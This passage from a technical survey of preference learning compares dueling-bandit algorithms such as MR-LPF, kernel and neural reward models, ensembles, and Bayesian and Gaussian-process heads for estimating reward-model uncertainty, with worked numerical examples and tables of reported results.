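to the total. Comparing two items that each lose to x* 80 per cent of the time adds 0.3, and comparing x* with itself adds nothing. The measure suits a recommender, whose users have to live with every option it shows them. If the comparisons are only a means to one final choice, the better measure is the regret of that choice alone.

### MR-LPF, round by round

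Kayal and colleagues call their algorithm Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback, or MR-LPF. It divides a budget of T comparisons into rounds. The first has √T comparisons, and each later one has √(N·T), where N is the size of the round before, until the budget runs out. With T = 10,000, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 comparisons. All items start as candidates, and every round has the same steps:

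1. Among the remaining candidates, find the pair with the largest uncertainty s, where s depends only on the pairs already compared in this round. Ask the judge about it, and repeat until the round is full.
2. Fit a kernel logistic regression to the answers from this round alone.
3. For every pair of candidates, compute an upper confidence bound on the probability that the first beats the second. Remove any candidate for which this bound is below 50 per cent against some rival.

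Suppose the fit gives an item a 30 per cent chance of beating some rival. With a margin of 15 points, the item is eliminated, because even the upper bound of 45 per cent is below one half. It would stay for another round if the margin were 25 points, since the upper bound would then be 55 per cent. If the bounds hold, the best item is never eliminated, because its true probability of winning is at least one half against every rival.

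Discarding old answers allows the narrower confidence bound described earlier. It wastes little data, since each round is usually much larger than the ones before it.

Two older algorithms for the same problem choose pairs differently. MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and colleagues, finds for each candidate the rival against which its guaranteed probability of winning is lowest. It then picks the candidate for which this lowest probability is highest and compares it with that rival. POP-BO, by Wenjie Xu and colleagues (2024), keeps one item from the previous comparison and pairs it with the item that has the highest optimistic chance of beating it. The table gives the regret bounds as Kayal and colleagues report them, where Γ is the maximum information gain after T comparisons. The last three columns use the growth rates of Γ from the overfitting section, ignore logarithms, and take ν = 1.5 for the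 Matérn kernel.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Squared-exponential | Matérn, 1 feature | Matérn, 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (Γ·T)^(3/4) | T^0.75 | T^0.94 | no guarantee |
| MaxMinLCB | κ²·Γ·√T | T^0.5 | T^0.75 | no guarantee |
| MR-LPF | √(Γ·T) | T^0.5 | T^0.63 | T^0.75 |

"No guarantee" means that the bound grows at least as fast as T, which makes it uninformative because total regret can never exceed T/2. MR-LPF's bound always grows more slowly than T, but with 32 features it grows as T^0.96. At that rate, halving the average regret per comparison would take about ten million times as many comparisons.

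The curvature constant κ does not appear in the last bound because the later rounds contain only close contests, but the bound holds only when T exceeds a constant that depends on κ. From the second round on, the algorithm sets κ to 6, which is valid only if no remaining candidate beats another more than 79 per cent of the time. The first round must ensure this using √T comparisons and the full κ. With κ = 22,028, this would take about three billion comparisons under the earlier confidence bound, even for a single repeated pair, so T would have to be near 10¹⁹.

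Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair with the largest sum of the two estimated utilities and the uncertainty in their difference. Its bound has a leading term without κ and a second term proportional to κ. For linear utilities, the second term grows only logarithmically with T.

### Are comparisons as good as scores?

Kayal and colleagues conclude from their bound that finding a nearly best item takes the same order of answers whether each answer is a comparison or a numerical score. With a Matérn kernel, both need about 1/ε^(2 + d/ν) answers to find an item that loses to the best one with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where d is the number of features and ν is the kernel's smoothness parameter.

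A calculation with the probit model makes this plausible. Suppose a judge could give each of two items a noisy score, and we kept only which score was higher. If the items are equally good, the comparison retains 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the information in the score difference about the utility difference. If the better item is three noise standard deviations ahead, it retains 1.5 per cent. So comparisons lose only a constant factor of the information as long as the items compared are close in utility, and MR-LPF increasingly chooses such pairs.

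"The same order" here means equal up to constant factors and logarithms, and the result relies on the assumptions of the confidence bound, such as a known kernel. Kayal and colleagues also call the match informal, because the lower bound for scores assumes normal noise, not the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry formula. The result also assumes that people's scores are no noisier than the impressions behind their choices. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, cite evidence that people find scores harder to give and that scores drift with mood, which would favour comparisons.

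### When uncertainty alone picks the pairs

Pásztor and colleagues compared six selection rules on seven test functions and on Yelp restaurant ratings, with 2,000 comparisons each and the same confidence bounds. One rule, MaxInP, keeps a set of items that could still be the best and always compares the most uncertain pair in that set. It had the highest regret, or tied for the highest, in seven of the eight tests. Its total regret on Yelp was 409, compared with 175 for MaxMinLCB. They report that MaxMinLCB consistently outperforms the other rules, but its average regret was the lowest in only four of the eight tests.

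MR-LPF also compares the most uncertain pair among the surviving candidates, but Kayal and colleagues found that it had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on every function they tried and on Yelp. In their plots, its regret starts high and drops sharply at the end of each round, when it removes bad items. The most likely reason MaxInP and MR-LPF performed differently is the width of their confidence bounds. A rule that explores all surviving candidates does well only if it removes bad ones quickly. Kayal and colleagues used margins far narrower than their theorem requires, so MR-LPF's low regret owes as much to tuning as to the theoretical guarantee. In tests by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, GINOP and MR-LPF performed about equally well with a kernel utility.

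### Trees instead of kernels, rankings instead of pairs

Models other than Gaussian processes can also guide these choices. *DT-PBO*, first released in December 2025, uses a decision tree to divide the items into groups and gives each group one utility. At each step, it chooses the split that best separates winners from losers, measured by how much more often the winner falls on one side than the other among the pairs the split separates. It then uses a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty of each group's utility.

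On eight test functions with an error-free simulated judge, the tree found better items than two Gaussian-process methods on three functions, which had many or moderately many local bumps. It did about as well as them on three others and worse on two smooth ones. It also ran 10 to 400 times faster. In a test on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the tree and the Gaussian process each found the favourite in fewer than nine questions for about 70 per cent of users. A simple knockout, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, always takes nine. Another advantage of the tree is that a user can read it and see, for example, that oiliness drives her choices.

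*DT-PBO*'s uncertainty estimates are cruder. The model assigns the same utility to every item in a group, so for any two of them it predicts a 50 per cent chance that either is preferred, with zero variance, even if nobody has ever compared them. The information criterion would score such a pair at zero, so *DT-PBO* needs a separate rule to ask about pairs within the most promising group. It also ignores uncertainty about the tree.

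The form of the question can also matter. Zintgraf and colleagues had users insert each new item into a ranking of all the earlier ones. This led to better utility models than pairwise questions did, and users preferred it. Both formats gave the model the same number of comparisons, but they probably didn't take users equal effort, because placing a new item in a list of 15 can take four mental comparisons.

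### Selecting data for language models

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) applies active selection to language models. Its kernel version estimates how often an answer would beat a randomly chosen one. It picks the prompt with the widest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates of its best answer's value, then compares the most promising answer with a random one. A random string of words would be too easy to beat, so the language-model version draws the opposing answers from the model as it was before preference training. It estimates uncertainty with dropout, running the network several times with different units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary.

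The tests covered eight combinations of model and dataset, with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. One language model supplied the preferences, and another judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original. Mehta and colleagues report that active selection beat uniform random selection, by more than 13 per cent in the best case. The advantage appeared mainly late in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few repetitions. This evidence is much weaker than that from the kernel experiments, and it involves no human judges.

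The paper's uncertainty formula also has a problem. It gives the standard deviation of a word's log-probability across the dropout runs without subtracting the mean. If every run gave a word a probability of 10 per cent, the true standard deviation would be zero, but the printed formula gives about 2.4 with ten runs. It would therefore favour text to which the model assigns low probability over text whose probability varies across runs. This may be only a misprint, but a program that followed it would confuse the two kinds of uncertainty that the Houlsby criterion separates.

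There are also general reasons to expect small gains on such data. Selection helps only if the candidate pairs differ in how much their answers would reveal. In a large pool where nearly every pair is new, most pairs may be about equally informative, so a random draw would be almost as good as the best choice. Training in batches reduces the gain further. Mehta and colleagues score a large batch of prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones, which may include near-duplicates. Asking about the same pair again yields less information. In the probit example, the first answer about an unexplored pair gives 0.41 bits and the second gives 0.24.

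## What changes when a neural network replaces the kernel

A fine-tuned language model has the same Bradley-Terry loss as kernel logistic regression, but nearly everything else differs. For example, the language model has no posterior variance, so Mehta and colleagues had to use dropout to choose comparisons.

| Part of the kernel model | What a fine-tuned reward model has instead | Status |
|---|---|---|
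| Stated prior | A random last layer on pretrained features | Implicit |
| Penalty on the function norm | Weight decay and early stopping | Implicit; exact again if the features are frozen |
| A single minimum | Many minima | Lost; recoverable by freezing the features |
| Posterior variance | One score | Lost; partly recoverable |
| Marginal likelihood | Held-out comparisons | Lost, but rarely missed |
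| Return to the prior far from the data | Extrapolation | Lost; hard to recover |

### The six parts in detail

A reward model has a prior of sorts. Training usually starts from r(x) = w·h(x), where h(x) is the pretrained model's final hidden state and w is random. If the entries of w are independent normal variables with variance s², the scores of any set of texts are jointly normal with covariance s²·h(x)·h(x'). An untrained reward model is therefore one draw from a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on the pretrained features. Anyone can inspect that kernel, but nobody chose it to describe human preferences. Training also starts from a single draw instead of averaging over all possible draws.

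Replacing the kernel with a neural network changes the norm penalty, as a network with two weights shows. Let f(x) = a·b·x, where x is a single feature. The utility is a straight line with slope c = ab, and a kernel model would penalise c². Weight decay penalises a² + b², whose smallest value for a given slope is 2|c|, reached when a and b have the same size. With many features, a penalty on |c| tends to set weak slopes to exactly zero, while a penalty on c² only shrinks them. Weight decay still limits the size of the function, but by a different measure, which has no such simple formula in a deep network.

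The same example shows why there is no longer a single minimum. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same utility and the same loss. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the slope is zero and the loss is higher if the feature predicts the judge's choices, which can't happen with a convex function. In a large network, by contrast, different random seeds can lead to different utilities that agree on the training pairs but disagree elsewhere. Freezing h and training only w turns the reward model back into a kernel model, which restores convexity and the exact norm penalty.

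Of the things lost when a neural network replaces the kernel, the marginal likelihood matters least. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead chose among versions of its reward model by their accuracy on pairs that people had verified. Little is lost by doing this when comparisons are plentiful, because ten thousand held-out pairs are enough to measure an accuracy of 80 per cent with a standard error of 0.4 points. The marginal likelihood was also an unreliable guide for trainable networks.

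A more serious change is that a network's predictions don't return to the prior for items unlike any in the data. Under a squared-exponential kernel, the predicted utility of such an item returns to zero and its variance to the prior value. Most current language models normalise the final hidden state, which keeps its length roughly constant, so the highest scores go to texts whose hidden states point in the direction of w, whether or not any judge has seen similar texts. A Gaussian process avoids this problem only with a suitable kernel. A linear kernel has the same flaw, as the prediction about Alice's room at 30 °C showed.

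### What the network offers in return

If the judges' choices depend on the word "not", fine-tuning can separate the hidden states of two answers that differ only by that word. A fixed kernel based on shared words would still treat the two answers as near-duplicates. A network also takes raw text as input, so nobody has to decide in advance which properties of an answer to measure.

The other gain is that a neural network can train on far more comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million comparisons using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Language models did most of the labelling and filtering, guided by a much smaller set of human judgements. A kernel model with one weight per comparison would need a Gram matrix with 26 million rows and columns, which would take up 5.4 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. The Gram matrix of the items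 would take up 21.6 petabytes if no answer appears twice.

Computation is a smaller obstacle than memory. Factorising the smaller matrix once takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter network for one pass through the data takes about 1.2 × 10²¹, assuming 500 tokens for each prompt and answer together and six operations per parameter per token. A program could avoid storing the matrix by recomputing its entries as needed, but a fit takes many passes over the matrix, and computing a posterior variance requires solving another system of the same size.

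None of this applies to a linear kernel on frozen features. The petabyte figure is for kernels with infinitely many features, whereas a linear model has one weight per feature. With 4,096 features, its posterior covariance takes 134 megabytes, however many comparisons there are.

### Random features and inducing points

*Random features* approximate such a kernel with a finite list of features. The squared-exponential kernel is the average of cos(ω·(x − x')) over normally distributed frequencies ω, so we can draw 5,000 frequencies and use the cosine and sine of each ω·x, which gives 10,000 features. The error in any kernel value has a standard deviation of at most 0.01. The model is then an ordinary logistic regression, and its covariance matrix takes 800 megabytes.

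The variances may be inaccurate even though the kernel values are accurate. Suppose the 26 million comparisons all involve texts that are dissimilar under the exact kernel. For a new pair unlike any of them, the exact model would keep the prior variance of 2 for the utility difference. With random features, every comparison gives a little information about all 10,000 weights. If each comparison has the weight of an even match and λ = 1, this variance falls to 2/(1 + 1,300), or about 0.0015, even though the data contain no information about the new texts. The linear kernel on 4,096 features has the same problem, because in any model with a fixed number of features, the variance eventually becomes small for every pair.

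Inducing points, the representative items used in variational inference, fail in the opposite direction, by leaving the model too uncertain. If Alice's inducing points are 15 and 19 °C, even a thousand comparisons of 25 with 27 °C will hardly move the estimate, because 25 °C has a kernel value of only 0.01 with the nearest inducing point. The variance there stays close to its prior value, which is safe but wastes the data.

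Simpson and Gurevych (2018) applied inducing points to Chu and Ghahramani's model in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*. With M inducing points, each training step on a small batch of P comparisons takes time on the order of M³ + MP, regardless of the size of the full dataset. They place the inducing points at the centres of clusters of similar items. Accuracy rose quickly with M and then levelled off, and they settled on M = 500. Their dataset had only 1,052 items, though, so they used nearly one inducing point for every two items. Whether a few thousand inducing points would be enough for 52 million answers depends on how tightly the answers cluster.

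### Very wide networks as kernel machines

One theoretical argument holds that a sufficiently wide network loses none of these parts, because it is a kernel machine already. As long as training changes the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, the output is close to

f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. This expression is linear in the weights, with g(x) as a fixed list of features. The kernel g(x)·g(x') is the *neural tangent kernel*. If the approximation held throughout training, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² would be kernel logistic regression, with one minimum, a function norm and a posterior variance.

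We can see how width matters by giving the small network q copies of its two weights for each feature, with slope

c = (a₁b₁ + … + a_q b_q)/√q.

Half of the copies start at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), so every slope is initially zero. The tangent kernel weights each feature by the average of a² + b² over its copies, which is 2 at the start. Under gradient descent with very small steps, this weight is 2√(1 + c²/q) when the slope reaches c.

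Suppose answers have two features, accuracy and length, and the compared answers differ only in accuracy. If the slope for accuracy reaches 5 and q is 2, the kernel's weight on accuracy grows to 3.7 times its initial value, while its weight on length stays the same. The labels have therefore changed which answers the model treats as similar. If q is 10,000, the weight on accuracy grows by only 0.1 per cent, so the network fits the data with nearly the same kernel it started with.

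The argument is therefore correct for networks whose features stay fixed, but those networks give up the main advantage of using a network, which is learning features. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the average output of a fully trained, infinitely wide network as a linear model on random features, and states that finite-width networks are not kernel methods. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that in the tangent-kernel limit, pretraining is no better than random initialisation for learning a new task, even if the whole network is then fine-tuned. Reward models owe most of their ability to pretraining, so this limit can't describe how they came about.

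A kernel model might still describe fine-tuning, the last step of training. Its features are the network's gradients at the pretrained weights, so they come from pretraining and stay fixed during fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaves like a kernel method when the task is phrased as filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this behaviour doesn't always appear, and adds a penalty during fine-tuning to produce it. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports measurements on the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3 that support a version of the kernel approximation for the output head.

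Malladi and colleagues wanted to explain why fine-tuning on a few dozen examples doesn't overfit, but training on 26 million comparisons gives the weights far more opportunity to change. Even where the tangent-kernel approximation holds, the kernel of an 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion features per text, so its posterior variance is usually impractical to compute.

Others dispute that tangent kernels are weak because their features are fixed. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, reports that these kernels do worse than ordinary networks even when feature learning is switched off in both. He attributes at least part of the gap to the simple optimisers that the theory assumes, and in his experiments a version of the infinite-width limit based on Adam-like training closed the gap. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve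 during training even in this limit. If these papers are right, kernel machines may be better than their reputation, but that wouldn't show that a particular fine-tuned reward model is a kernel machine.

### Neural dueling bandits

In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) apply the tangent-kernel theory to preferences. They train a network on the Bradley-Terry loss, with a penalty on its distance from the initial weights, and prove a confidence bound for the difference between the utilities of any two options. The bound has the same structure as those for kernel logistic regression, with the network's gradients at the initial weights as features. In each round, their algorithm picks the option with the highest estimated utility and pairs it with the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Another version picks the second option by random sampling.

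The proof requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as T¹⁴, where T is the number of comparisons. For 100 comparisons, that is 10²⁸ units per layer, ignoring the other factors in the condition. The experiments use two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 2,800 weights. They also make three sensible changes to the algorithm in the theorem. The tested version recomputes the gradients at the current weights, penalises the size of the weights instead of their distance from their starting values, and sets the multiplier in the confidence bound to 1.

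In the tests, a simulated judge had the utility 10(x·θ)² or cos(3x·θ), with five features and five options per round. Both versions of the algorithm had lower regret than three methods that assume a linear utility, as expected, since no linear function comes close to either curve. Verma and colleagues justify using a network by saying that Gaussian processes have limited expressive power, but they didn't test a Gaussian process. The kernel (x·x')² can represent the first utility exactly with only 15 free coefficients, so a Gaussian process using it would have been a strong baseline.

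A follow-up by Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, presents a method that also chooses which prompt to ask about. Its experiments again use networks with 50 units per layer and simulated judges, and it leaves language models to future work. These papers show that a small network can guide the choice of comparisons when the utility is nonlinear, but they provide no evidence that it does so better than a kernel.

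### Kernels and networks on the same texts

In the most direct comparison on text, Simpson and Gurevych (2018) predicted which of two arguments from online debates people find more convincing. The cleaned data had 11,642 comparisons in 32 sets, one for each side of 16 topics. They trained each model on 31 sets and tested it on the remaining one. The neural network was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions. Only its word vectors were pretrained.

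The inputs were either word vectors alone or word vectors plus about 32,000 hand-designed linguistic features. The Gaussian-process ranker used the average of each argument's word vectors. The "pair classifier" is a Gaussian process that takes the features of both arguments as one input and does not assign a utility to either argument.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Log loss | Rank correlation | Accuracy, noisy labels |
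|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | word vectors | 76% | 0.64 | 0.37 | – |
| Gaussian-process ranker | word vectors | 71% | 1.12 | 0.44 | – |
| LSTM network | both | 77% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 73% |
| Support vector machine | both | 79% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Gaussian-process ranker | both | 79% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 77% |
| Ranker with tuned length-scales | both | 80% | 0.51 | 0.67 | – |
| Gaussian-process pair classifier | both | 81% | 0.43 | – | 73% |

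With word vectors alone, the network predicted choices better than the ranker, whose log loss was worse than that of a coin flip. Averaging the vectors discards word order, which the kernel could not recover. When hand-designed features were added, supplying some of the missing information, the ranker did slightly better than the network. Its lead was larger on noisy labels from single crowd workers, which sometimes contradict each other. When each model chose its own training pairs, the ranker reached 70 per cent accuracy with 100 labels, while neither the network nor the support vector machine reached that with 400.

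Most of the large gap in rank correlation came from Thurstone's noise model rather than from the Gaussian process. To produce rankings, the network and the support vector machine learned from scores that PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, had computed from the comparisons. When Simpson and Gurevych replaced those scores with utilities fitted by the probit likelihood and kept a support vector machine, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.63. Tuning the length-scales by marginal likelihood raised the accuracy by a point but worsened the log loss, a mild case of the overfitting seen with other kernels.

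Pretrained language models have since made the hand-designed features unnecessary. A developer can run each text through a frozen language model once, store the resulting vector (its embedding), and fit a simple model to these embeddings. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for doing reward-model research this way because training then takes little compute and other groups can repeat it on an ordinary processor. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* compared small models on such embeddings by how much answers improved when each model picked the best of several. Plain classifiers, including boosted decision trees, generally did better than a small network trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. Kernel logistic regression with the pair kernel would also work for that loss, although the paper treats a network as the only practical choice.

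Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, measured how much freezing the network reduces performance. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 language models on 95,017 comparisons, froze them, and fitted five linear functions of their hidden states to quality scores from two stronger language models. The reward is the average of the five functions. The table gives the mean score on four benchmarks.

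| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on comparisons, frozen, then linear fit | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Linear fit on the original language model | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned on comparisons only | 61.3% | 62.5% |

Adapting the features to preferences added only one to two points. The linear fits learned from detailed scores and the fine-tuned model only from comparisons, so the bottom row doesn't show that frozen features are better than fine-tuning. The linear fits used the answers from 9,400 pairs, with up to 49,152 features each. At that size, the pair Gram matrix takes 0.7 gigabytes, so an exact kernel model would run on a laptop, but nobody seems to have tried one on this data.

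Large-scale fine-tuning still performs much better. The 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million comparisons also started from Qwen3, and it scored 78, 73 and 83 per cent on RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench. The best version from Wang and colleagues scored 70, 65 and 73. The two teams' scoring isn't identical, but leniency doesn't explain the gap on RM-Bench, because an older reward model that both teams tested did worse there in Liu and colleagues' evaluation. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from trainable features and how much from having over 200 times as many comparisons. *RewardUQ* suggests that the features matter, since its heads on frozen general-purpose models did worse than fine-tuned ones but did much better on a backbone already trained as a reward model.

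For images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise obtained strong reward models from a linear function of frozen features. It also found that higher accuracy on comparisons does not always lead to better choices among a model's own outputs.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

The usual substitute for the posterior variance is the disagreement among the members of an ensemble. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested it on human comparisons of text summaries. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave it its own randomly initialized last layer, and fine-tuned all of its weights on its own random half of the comparisons.

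The members' average predictions were well calibrated, but their disagreement was of little use for choosing comparisons. The program picked 4,096 comparisons, each from 16 random candidates. None of the three selection rules, including one that chose the pair on which the members disagreed most, did significantly better than picking at random.

That failure could have come from the selection rule or from a dataset whose pairs are all about equally informative. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement was a poor guide to error, and they suspected that the shared pretrained model had made the members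 too similar.

For example, suppose each ensemble member's error on a pair has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation 0.9. The expected variance within the ensemble is then only 0.1, so the typical error estimated from the spread is 0.32. The average of 42 members has a typical error of 0.95, because averaging reduces only the error that members don't share. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough. More members would give a more precise estimate of the unshared error but wouldn't help estimate the shared error. Draws from a Gaussian-process posterior don't have this problem if the prior is right, because their spread matches the remaining uncertainty.

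Later results are better but uneven. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) used several methods to select the predictions most likely to be reliable on three preference datasets. Ensembles and dropout generally did better than random selection, but the margin varied with the dataset and the measure. Gleave and Irving had suggested pretraining several language models so that the ensemble members would differ from the start. Some developers instead share even more of the model among ensemble members to save computing resources. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten linear heads on one copy of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the ensemble takes up 9 gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 for ten separate models. These heads can differ only in how they weight the shared features. If the backbone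 gives a correct answer and a wrong one nearly the same hidden state, every head will score the two almost equally, and the ensemble will show almost no disagreement about which is better.

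## Gaussian-process layers and Bayesian heads on language-model reward models

The way to give a reward model a posterior variance that takes the least computation is to replace only its last layer. The language model still converts the prompt and answer into a hidden state h, a list of a few thousand numbers. A small statistical model then converts h into a score and a variance. This model can be a Bayesian linear head, which is a linear function with a prior on its weights, or a Gaussian-process layer, whose kernel measures the similarity between hidden states.

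### The Bayesian linear head

Let the score of an answer x be r(x) = θ·h(x), and give each weight in θ an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. For comparison i, let zᵢ be the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the other. The Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's choice is σ(θ·zᵢ), so the posterior peak minimises

Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−θ·zᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

This is kernel logistic regression with the linear kernel k(x, x') = h(x)·h(x'), so the kernel between pairs i and j is zᵢ·zⱼ. At the minimum, θ is the sum of the zᵢ weighted by αᵢ, so ‖θ‖² equals the squared function norm αᵀKα.

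The Laplace approximation needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the peak:

H = λI + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, with wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

For a new pair whose hidden states differ by z, the utility difference has variance zᵀH⁻¹z. A standard matrix identity turns this into

(v − cᵀ(K + λW⁻¹)⁻¹c) / λ,

where v = z·z and c holds the products of z with the training differences. With λ = 1, this is the posterior variance of the kernel logistic model. The only practical difference is that H has one row per feature, while K has one row per comparison.

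Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that computing the variance takes only one matrix-vector product per answer. With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million multiplications, a few millionths of the work of running an 8-billion-parameter model on a 500-token text. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71 per cent. A Bayesian head avoids this sampling error because it computes the variance from a formula.

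A Bayesian head's posterior also measures something different from the spread of an ensemble of linear heads on the same frozen features. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, ten identically configured reward models gave clearly different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. But linear heads trained to convergence with the same penalty and data would all agree, because the loss has a single minimum. Without a penalty, each head keeps its random starting weights along directions that no comparison tests, so the spread there works as a crude prior. Along tested directions, the heads move towards the same values even if only a few comparisons support them, whereas a posterior would still be uncertain.

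### Dropping the curvature weights

*RewardUQ* leaves the weights wᵢ out of the Hessian. The weights depend on θ, so a program that keeps collecting comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum after every update. Without them, it only adds one new term zzᵀ for each new comparison.

This shortcut treats every comparison as a direct measurement of the utility difference with noise variance 1, but the correct variance is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 100 for a pair where the judge picks the same response 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect for a pair with prior variance 1 and 100 comparisons.

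| Result | Standard deviation with weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

A weight of 1 makes the intervals too narrow because it is four times the largest possible value. The confidence bounds for kernel logistic regression are instead too wide, because they give every comparison the smallest possible weight, 1/κ.

The printed formulas have a second mismatch, because the fitting loss averages over the n comparisons while the Hessian sums over them. This makes the penalty in the fit n times as strong as the one in the variance. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the fit implies a prior standard deviation of 0.04 for each model weight, but the variance formula assumes 10. The mismatch widens the intervals along directions the comparisons don't test, while dropping the comparison weights from the Hessian narrows them along tested directions.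 *RewardUQ* then draws each interval half a standard deviation either side of the score, which would cover the true score only 38 per cent of the time even if the variance were right. The widths can still help to rank answers by familiarity, but the intervals aren't credible intervals.

### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian linear head with three alternatives:

- twenty small neural networks on a frozen language model;
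- eight separately trained low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weight matrices;
- a model trained by direct preference optimisation, with 20 random dropout patterns.

The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the adapters and the dropout method were used only with models of up to 4 billion. All settings came from a search on UltraFeedback, and the final test was RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners.

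The main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. If a is the accuracy, T the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and F the share on which it is confident and wrong, the score is

T / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F / (1 − a + 0.2a).

A model that gets 80 of 100 predictions right and is confident in all of them scores 0.40. If it is instead confident in only 60 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones, it scores 0.58.

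The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* doesn't recommend a single method. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen backbone trailed the others on a general-purpose model but did much better on a Skywork model already trained as a reward model. Gains shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

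The predicted probabilities were reasonably calibrated, with an average error typically below 10 percentage points. The calibration error of the bounds was also small, but this is weak evidence because the measure only counts bounds that are too tight, so an interval from 0 to 100 per cent would have no error.

The Skywork backbones performed well, but they also make the head's variance harder to interpret. They had already learned from 26 million comparisons, while the variance reflects only those used to fit the head. It therefore doesn't account for most of the evidence behind the features or for any mistakes in them.

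### A Gaussian-process layer for pairs

Xu and colleagues use a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, or SNGP, an existing method that combines a Gaussian-process layer with a limit on how far parts of the network can stretch distances. Their model scores both answers together, which avoids the free constant in single-answer scores. It works in three steps:

1. The network turns the pair into a hidden state h, and the last layer computes 4,096 random features φ(h) = √(2/4096)·cos(Wh + b), where W and b are random and stay fixed. The logit, or predicted log-odds, is g = β·φ(h). Training adjusts β and the whole network.
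2. After two passes through the data, the weights are frozen, and a third pass computes Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ.
3. For a new pair, the program divides g by u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ) and uses u as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

This is a Bayesian linear head on cosine features that keeps the curvature weights. Its kernel approximates a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 on the hidden states. Here τ is the penalty, and λ only scales the variance.

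The division approximates an average over the posterior. If the logit has mean g and variance V, the average probability is close to σ(g/√(1 + πV/8)). Xu and colleagues replace π/8 with λ = 10, which is about 25 times larger. For a logit of 2 and V = 0.11, the usual correction lowers the predicted probability from 88.1 to 87.6 per cent, while theirs lowers it to 80 per cent. This makes u more useful for ordering pairs than for correcting probabilities.

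An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on 6,766 comparisons, with and without the new layer. Adding the layer, which provides the variance, lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.7 to 87.3 per cent on RewardBench and from 68.7 to 68.0 per cent on RM-Bench, a harder test that penalises judging by style.

Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and compared this with sending the same number of random pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

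| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

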